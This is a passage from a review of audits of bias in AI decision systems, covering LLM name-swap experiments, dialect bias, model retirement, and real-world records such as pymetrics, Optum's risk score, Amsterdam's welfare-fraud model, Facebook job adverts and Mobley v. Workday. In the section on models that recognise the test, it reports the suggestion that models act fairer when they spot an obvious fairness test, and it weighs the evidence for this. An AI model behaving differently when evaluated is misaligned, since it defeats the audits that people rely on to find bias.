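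Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each field and put 40 names on every profile. Across 40,726 requests, five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. The researchers fixed their main test before collecting any data.

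The study included 36 planned comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and of women's names with men's, across three fields and three formats. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring decisions, Black-named candidates did 0.2 points worse than white-named ones, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

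To find out what size of disparity their rankings could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage data. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48. They measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the rankings could have missed effects of that size. After seeing the first results, they collected more hiring rankings, which put an upper bound of 0.052 positions on any gap between Black and white applicants. That bound is smaller than the penalty Lukk reported, but his penalty was for Asian claimants, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

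A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic signal. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found a similar pattern using 210 résumés and four models. The models showed little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with caste, but the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. An employer can correct for this fairly easily by shuffling the list and averaging several runs.

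### Why the results differ

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested the same model, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found that it rated Black-named candidates only 0.03 standard deviations higher, which was not significant.

The choice of candidates may account for some of this. Changing the name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the candidate is borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran's confidence interval for hiring is very narrow for 2,400 decisions, which suggests that a model's decision about a profile hardly ever changed with the name. If few of the 12 hiring profiles were borderline, the name could have affected few of the decisions. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job-candidate combinations, and Qwen's answers differed in 5.6 percent of the pairs.

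The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Before correction, Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black-named applicants slightly higher in both hiring (by 0.047 points) and lending (0.045). *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the profiles, found small effects in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a specialised screening model called JEV, also found small biases, which arose mainly from names. These results give fairly good support for a small advantage for minority names when recent models judge applicants one at a time, but not for a large penalty, at least when a name is the only signal.

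Rating and ranking may still produce different results, but the evidence is weaker than Lukk suggests. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran his aid requests on their own five models, both effects had the same direction as in his results, but neither was significant. They also allowed ties in their rankings, and part of the reversal could come from forcing a model to put equal candidates in order.

**The type of decision** seems to matter more. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 separate questions about hiring and pay. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women lower pay. Keita and colleagues also had five models each play two kinds of recruiter, and in all ten combinations the models estimated salaries between 1 and 2.8 percent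 higher for men. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions. A plausible reason is that a salary question prompts the model to predict what people actually earn, and men earn more.

Keita and colleagues, however, changed pronouns and descriptions as well as names, using words such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers detected this effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap.

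The wording of the instructions had almost no effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment. Under one reworded instruction, applications with Black names first appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower, but the researchers noticed that those applications were weaker to begin with. When they compared names on the same applications, which is the purpose of matching, the difference fell to 0.01.

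Larger changes to the prompt can affect the measured bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advertisement instead. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered the scores that models acting as recruiters gave to non-white candidates. But they used six small models and stated each candidate's race or sex outright, and they found in a follow-up test that this label was the main cause. Their result therefore applies more to small models given explicit labels than to résumés with names.

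Many experimenters switch off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, though an employer might leave it on. Gao and colleagues switched it off for the GPT-5 family, and Vohra and Ravikiran did so wherever the provider allowed it. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning on, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The rerun gives no sign that switching off reasoning hid a larger bias, but two models in one field are too few to be conclusive.

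Names signal class as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their test and found that the social class the models associated with a name closely followed race. A gap in how models treat different names may therefore be partly a response to class. That makes little difference to an applicant who loses an interview because of her name, but it affects how far the result applies to Black applicants whose names signal neither race nor class.

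Some apparent bias is also a statistical mistake. In their first draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same request. The first gap was 2.4 times the second, which they read as a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so the ratio would have been nearly as large without any bias.

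### Models that recognise the test

Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name are an obvious test of bias, and a model may respond to them differently than it would in ordinary work. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all the models split the money equally nearly every time. He then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story, balancing the stories across the experiment so that no group had better ones overall. Equal splits by race fell to a median of 2 percent, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

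Lukk suggests that the models recognised the obvious test, but he also gives a more charitable explanation, that equal shares are correct for equal claims. The ties aren't specific to race. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models tied those every time too.

Part of the rise from $36 to $121 may also be due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, and that average rises whenever the amounts vary more, even if no group is favoured. Disguised requests make the amounts vary a great deal. By comparison, a claimant who lost a job through no fault of their own received $469 more than one whose own choice had caused the problem.

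Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models directly what a request had been for. The wording of this question mattered a good deal.

| Type of request | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words | Called a fairness test, from a list of options |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, different names | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised test of race | 2% | 70% |
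| Disguised, with no racial difference | 5% | 74% |

Models chose "fairness test" about as often when race didn't vary, so the list evidently suggested the answer. When answering in their own words, they almost never recognised the disguised version, and they never described a single application as a fairness test. Gao and colleagues showed their models one candidate at a time, so recognition probably doesn't explain their results. Recognition is a bigger worry for tests that put identical candidates side by side, because these can't distinguish a fair model from one that is careful only when it recognises the test.

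### Dialect as a signal

The way people write can reveal their background even when no name is given. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Models in that study expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair had one tweet in African American English and one with the same meaning in standard American English. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they were given both tweets together.

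This is the opposite of the result for names, where models tied applications that were identical except for the name when they were compared side by side. The difference makes sense if models treat a name as irrelevant to an application but treat dialect as evidence about the writer. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. That conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding and counts against the idea that models avoid bias whenever a test is obviously about race.

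Rating tweets differs from making hiring decisions. Few people write a résumé in dialect, although they may use it in a cover letter or a chat with a recruitment bot. Crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions, which may also be more formal than the original tweets. But the results fit other evidence. Reward models are less accurate on text converted to African American English, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested favored standard English when continuing text in the dialect.

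Removing names from applications would not remove every demographic signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine open models picked up demographic information from the prose of résumés that had no names.

### What identical applications leave out

Because only the signal differs within a pair, a consistent gap is good evidence that the signal caused it. But the test cannot detect any disadvantage that comes from the rest of the application, which is identical in both versions. At the customer-service company, for example, 40 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men had taken a career break. A tool that rejected only the applicants with a break would pass the test, because changing the name would never change the decision. It would still select 60 percent of the women and 96 percent of the men, an impact ratio of 0.63.

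A tool can also pass a matched-pair test because it makes little use of the applications' content. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tester should therefore include some clearly unsuitable candidates and check that the tool rejects them.

Tests of average differences can also miss instability. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job varied more, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, a change of name could help or hurt a candidate from any group. Some applicants would therefore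 gain or lose an interview because of their names, even though average differences would be small.

Matched-pair experiments also do not show what recruiters do with a model's advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment with 528 people in which participants followed the recommendations of a moderately biased AI up to 90 percent of the time. Finding out how often that happens at work, and who gets hired as a result, requires records of real decisions.

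### How long a result lasts

A company that rents a model from a provider may no longer be using the model it tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined this by having models decide how much a venture fund should invest in a start-up. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

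Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than those from less prestigious universities in all 16 runs of the main pitch. Five other pitches gave much the same result, except in a few cases, all involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A university is not a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't argue that the premium is unfair. But the premium would disadvantage a group whose members are less likely to attend elite universities, and an experiment that changed only names would not detect it.

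The premium lasted longer than the models did.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026. |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026. |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company withdrew it in May 2026 from the service that Facchini had used. |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it in late 2026 but planned to shut it down in January 2027. |

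GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could test again under the same name. Its advantage for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the test had changed significantly, though no single change remained significant under the strictest analysis. Five weeks later the university advantage was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change over the year. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it ran, and has no record of which version answered in 2025.

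Replacement models had the same bias in different forms. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders more often than others by 7 percentage points, and for its successor the difference was 33 points. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so a company that checked only the amounts would have thought the newer model fairer.

Standardised effects can also mislead here. Between the older and newer Mistral models, the premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, although in euros it fell from about 24,000 to 20,000. The newer model's amounts varied less, so a smaller gap in euros equalled more standard deviations. For the same reason, standardised effects from a test with one fixed pitch aren't comparable with those from a test with thousands of different jobs.

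Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although their policies stated six. A provider can also switch an existing name to a different model. Since October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in its change log. Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact version in every response and companies repeat their tests whenever the model changes instead of once a year. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid most of this problem because it decides when the model changes.

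## Records of systems in use

Few organisations share records of the decisions their systems have made about real applicants, patients or benefit claimants. The evidence therefore comes from a handful of cases in which a company, hospital or city shared its records, and from outsiders who bought adverts or went to court.

Records of a system in use can show the size of the gap between groups among the people it has judged. They usually can't be used to explain the gap, and they seldom show what people would have decided without the system.

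### Adverse impact, job by job

The hiring company pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records for December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its database. Applicants who score 0.5 or more get a "recommend". On average, 42 percent of applicants to a position score below that. Employers probably reject most of them without looking at their applications, since the average position attracts 2,404.

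The pooled results for all positions look acceptable.

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had found the same in an earlier pooled analysis. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. On that test, 82 positions (10.62 percent) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black people, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.32 percent of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74 percent of all applications from Asian people.

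Pooling results across jobs can hide differences that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against white applicants |
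| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Reversals this strong were rare in the pymetrics records, where only 0.5 percent of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Averaging large gaps at some positions with smaller ones elsewhere probably hid more disparity than reversals did. Black people sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, and Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more of these would have succeeded at the most favoured group's rate, a gap of 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black people, the same 11,513 amount to only about 7 points. The 29-point figure may be somewhat too high, because the calculation includes only positions that had already shown a large gap.

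The result is surprising because pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy this constraint on the vendor's data but violate it on applicants for a particular job. Sarah Bana, one of Bommasani's co-authors, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she suspects behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In one game, players pop balloons to show their tolerance of risk, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be diverse. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence for any of this.

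Most applicants did not state their race, which can distort the measured gaps in either direction. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, because they had to leave out positions where few applicants answered. They also had no data on later job performance, so they can't tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good employees or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", but the records can't establish an increase, because nobody knows whom these employers would have picked without pymetrics.

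### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Because so many employers used pymetrics, the records also show what happened to people who applied to several of them. Employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant to two companies could get the same score from both. Even when the models differed, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application to employers using pymetrics during that time.

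If every position independently rejected half its applicants, about 6 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 0.1 percent of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10 and 4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's real rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications.

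They found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment with invented applications, where the employers' decisions fitted the assumption of independence well. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison only weakly supports this, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, and careful human recruiters would also repeatedly reject a weak one. Without a separate measure of applicants' ability, the records can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

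To estimate how hard it was for these applicants to avoid being rejected everywhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to rerun its models for 1,000 random applicants, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person would have received at least 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter. Because people can't apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applications only to jobs that attracted some of the same applicants. A person would then need 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

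In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If several firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the second firm takes the first firm's runner-up, and so on. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless however many algorithms the firms use. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one shared ranking than in the combined effect of many different ones.

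Their argument is convincing about the number of jobless people but does not settle who they are. A shared model that penalises an irrelevant trait will do so at every firm, while several models with different faults will spread the harm across more people. Hedden and Raghavan accept the related point that several different algorithms, each as good as the shared one, bring more information to the market as a whole, much as the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess.

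### Health costs in place of health

The pymetrics records show a gap but not its cause. In a well-known medical case, researchers had enough data to find both. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialist nurses, and published their results in *Science* in 2019. The program gave each patient a risk score. At the teaching hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 percent.

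The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with their diagnoses and test results. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The program did not use race but predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and at a given score, care for Black and white patients cost about the same. But a Black patient's care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because Black patients had less access to care. A program that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

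A test against the program's own label, cost, would have missed this fault, but the hospital's records also included a separate measure of health.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patient above the cutoff with the sickest Black patient below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same records to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

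The program's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This result comes from re-scoring past patients, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enrol.

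Newspapers identified the developer as Optum, which replied that its model predicted cost well, as intended, and that hospitals should also consider other information. New York's regulators wrote to Optum's owner, UnitedHealth, about the program. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals that receive federal money to look for discrimination in such tools.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

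According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, an algorithm played a leading role in a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Lighthouse also found that an algorithm in Rotterdam targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told the journalists that it had never tested for this kind of bias, according to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

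Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* mentions municipal records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. An employee checked each flagged application. The city hired consultants, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and asked a council of welfare recipients for advice. The council sharply criticised the project.

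Early tests showed ethnic bias, so the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others, and believed this had fixed the problem. It piloted the model on real applications from April to July 2023. Lighthouse reports that the model was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the case with Lighthouse, reported that the bias had partly changed direction. Before the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged more people with migrant backgrounds, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and more women. The city shelved the project in autumn 2024.

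A correction can fail in this way even if everyone applies it correctly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40 percent of honest applicants with irregular incomes and 10 percent of other honest applicants. In the old cases, a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women had irregular incomes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases: share with irregular incomes | 20% | 20% |
| Old cases: wrongly marked | 16% | 16% |
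| New applications: share with irregular incomes | 20% | 50% |
| New applications: wrongly marked | 16% | 25% |

The model has not changed, but the women who apply this year differ from those in the files. Some of the change in Amsterdam may also be due to chance, since a pilot of a few months includes a limited number of people from each group.

Lighthouse's method of obtaining evidence may be useful elsewhere. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on how the model had scored real applicants. Instead, the journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the data, and Lighthouse received only totals for each group.

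Amsterdam stopped using the model, but those involved drew different conclusions from the failure. Some think a better process could still produce a fair model, and others think governments should not use such models on welfare claimants at all. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, a pilot with a firm date for deciding whether to stop is more useful than another round of tests before launch.

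### Who sees a job advert

An algorithm can also affect hiring before anyone applies, by determining who finds out about a job. Facebook holds an auction for each advertising space in a user's feed. In simplified form, an advert's bid is the amount the advertiser offers for a click, multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will click. Suppose a garage offers €1 per click for an advert seeking mechanics, and Facebook's model puts the chance of a click at 2.1 percent for men and 1.9 percent for women. The garage's bids are then worth 2.1 cents for men and 1.9 cents for women. If every rival bid is worth 2 cents, only men see the advert, even though the garage didn't ask for men and the difference in predicted interest was slight.

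In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts on Facebook to measure how much an advert's content affected who saw it. They gave adverts for different jobs the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the timber industry reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and adverts for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75 percent Black. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which Black and white users lived in different regions, and then counted views by region.

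A difference in qualifications might explain why Facebook showed forestry adverts to a smaller share of women, so in 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann compared adverts for jobs that require the same qualifications. Domino's and Instacart both advertised for delivery drivers, but most of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. Facebook's audience for the Instacart advert included a larger share of women than its audience for the Domino's advert. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large advertising platform can avoid it.

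The campaign group Global Witness got similar results in the United Kingdom in 2021. Men made up 96 percent of the people who saw its advert for mechanics, and women 95 percent of those who saw its advert for nursery nurses. Facebook replied that its system uses different kinds of information to show people the adverts that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings. Its owner, Meta, has also pointed out that it restricts how advertisers can target job adverts, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because none of these investigators had targeted either sex. In the United States, Meta later introduced a system that compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. It built this for housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the government and then extended it to jobs. The Netherlands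 Institute for Human Rights concluded in 2025 that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex, though its decisions are not binding.

Counting views can't show which part of an advertising auction causes a skew. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in 2019 that their advert for careers in science and technology, intended for both sexes, reached over 20 percent more men than women. They traced the difference to other advertisers paying more to reach young women. A fixed budget therefore buys more views from men, even if women are just as likely to click.

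### Mobley v. Workday

A court can force a company to produce records that it would not give to researchers. One closely watched hiring case is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' theory that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this and told Claims Journal that its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

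The judge, Rita Lin, has so far ruled only on which claims may go ahead and who may join them.

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mobley sues. | |
| July 2024 | Lin refuses to dismiss the case. | Mobley may argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had a disparate impact. Claims of intentional discrimination fail. |
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally lets applicants aged 40 or over sue as a group. | More than 15,000 people have since joined. |
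| June 2026 | Lin refuses to dismiss most of the newer claims. | Claims under California law and about disability continue. A claim about Asian American applicants fails on procedural grounds. |
| September 2026 | The plaintiffs ask to represent much larger classes of applicants. | Undecided |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks Lin to break up the age group. | Undecided, with a hearing on 9 March 2027 |

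None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. At the first stage, Mobley only had to allege enough for a valid claim, including that Workday could be liable as an "agent" without being his employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for the provisional age group a low bar. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), courts look more closely after the two sides exchange evidence, and employers typically ask then for the group to be broken up. Workday has now done so. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the June 2026 decision wasn't a final ruling on the merits either.

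Workday's November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it may be to prove a disparity. The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that any of these features scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

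Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison proves little in either direction. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, count more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. On those figures, about 92 percent of applications lead to no offer, so people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejection whether or not the employer had switched on a feature. A useful comparison would use each group's selection rates at employers with and without the features.

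### Whether people would have done better

An employer who abandons a biased model usually has people read applications instead. Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of the positions in their experiment. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6 percent of pymetrics positions that had adverse impact. Kline and colleagues' applicants were equally qualified on paper, so the 7 percent reflects a response to the name, whereas the pymetrics figure includes every large gap in selection rates, whatever its cause.

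Some employers have kept records from before and after they adopted an algorithm. In 2008 David Autor and David Scarborough published a study of 1,363 shops in a US retail chain that replaced informal hiring with a computerised test. Minority applicants scored worse on the test, but their share of the jobs didn't change, probably because managers' informal judgements had already put them at a similar disadvantage. Both minority and white employees hired with the test stayed longer than those hired informally.

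Bo Cowgill ran an experiment at a company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm chose some applicants for interview whom the human screeners would have rejected, and the interviewers didn't know who had chosen them. These applicants were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than applicants both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They were also more likely to come from less prestigious universities and to lack a personal referral.

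The design of a hiring algorithm can affect whether it selects more or fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters do. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used one company's hiring records to compare its recruiters with two kinds of model. Both kinds chose stronger candidates than the recruiters did. The first learned only from past successes and chose far fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters. The second gave extra credit to types of applicant the company knew little about, and it chose more Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters.

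Records of bail decisions can't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues found a partial way round this in a 2018 study of New York City, where some judges release more defendants than others and the courts assign cases more or less at random. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed the same share of defendants as the stricter judges. They then compared its results with those judges' results. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed appearances. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

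In these simulations the algorithm decided alone, but judges can usually overrule a score. Alex Albright studied judges' decisions in Kentucky after the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges overruled the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Bommasani and colleagues cite a similar result from Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis's study of hiring at one large company, where human judgements made with algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgements alone. An audit that examined only the algorithm's output would not detect either problem.

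Bana recommends that employers learn more about their own systems by letting a random selection of applicants past the algorithm and seeing how they do. For an average pymetrics position, about 1,000 applicants fail to get a recommendation, so letting through 5 percent of them would give recruiters 50 more people to consider. If they do as well as the recommended applicants, the model is turning away good candidates. Fifty people are too few to compare racial groups, so an employer would have to combine the results from many positions or several years. It would also have to hide the model's recommendations from the interviewers, who might otherwise simply agree with them.

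## What ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards ask for

Relabelling a sample of records or repeating a test after an update takes time and money, so it tends not to happen unless somebody is responsible for it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organising such work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2023 with the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards (ISO, 2023). Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow it, and doing so is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

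ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for its products. The best-known standard of this type is ISO 9001, which covers quality. It requires a bolt maker to set a strength, check the bolts and deal with the cause when they fail, but it doesn't specify how strong the bolts must be. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this approach to AI and has the same outline. The organisation works out its situation and whom its AI affects (clause 4), and its leaders set a policy (5). It then plans for risks (6), provides staff and records (7), carries out the plans (8), checks the results (9) and corrects what went wrong (10).

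The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), is identical to the international edition. In Europe, the standards body CEN approved the ISO (2023) text without modification on 13 March 2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, then had until September to make it a national standard. Adoption alone does not create a presumption that a certified organisation complies with the EU AI Act, since only harmonised standards can do that.

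### Where bias comes in

An organisation must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 to claim that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for reducing risk, such as recording where data came from. The organisation may leave out a control if it gives a reason. Annex B has guidance on each control under a matching number, so B.7.4 covers control A.7.4. The organisation must consider this guidance, but it doesn't have to follow it or explain why it hasn't.

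The words "bias" and "fairness" do not appear in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 or in any of its 38 controls. They appear only in the guidance annexes, apart from a mention of fairness in the introduction. One passage in the annexes begins "if an organization defines 'fairness' as one objective", so an organisation may choose not to. Its duties on bias therefore come from more general requirements to assess risks and impacts.

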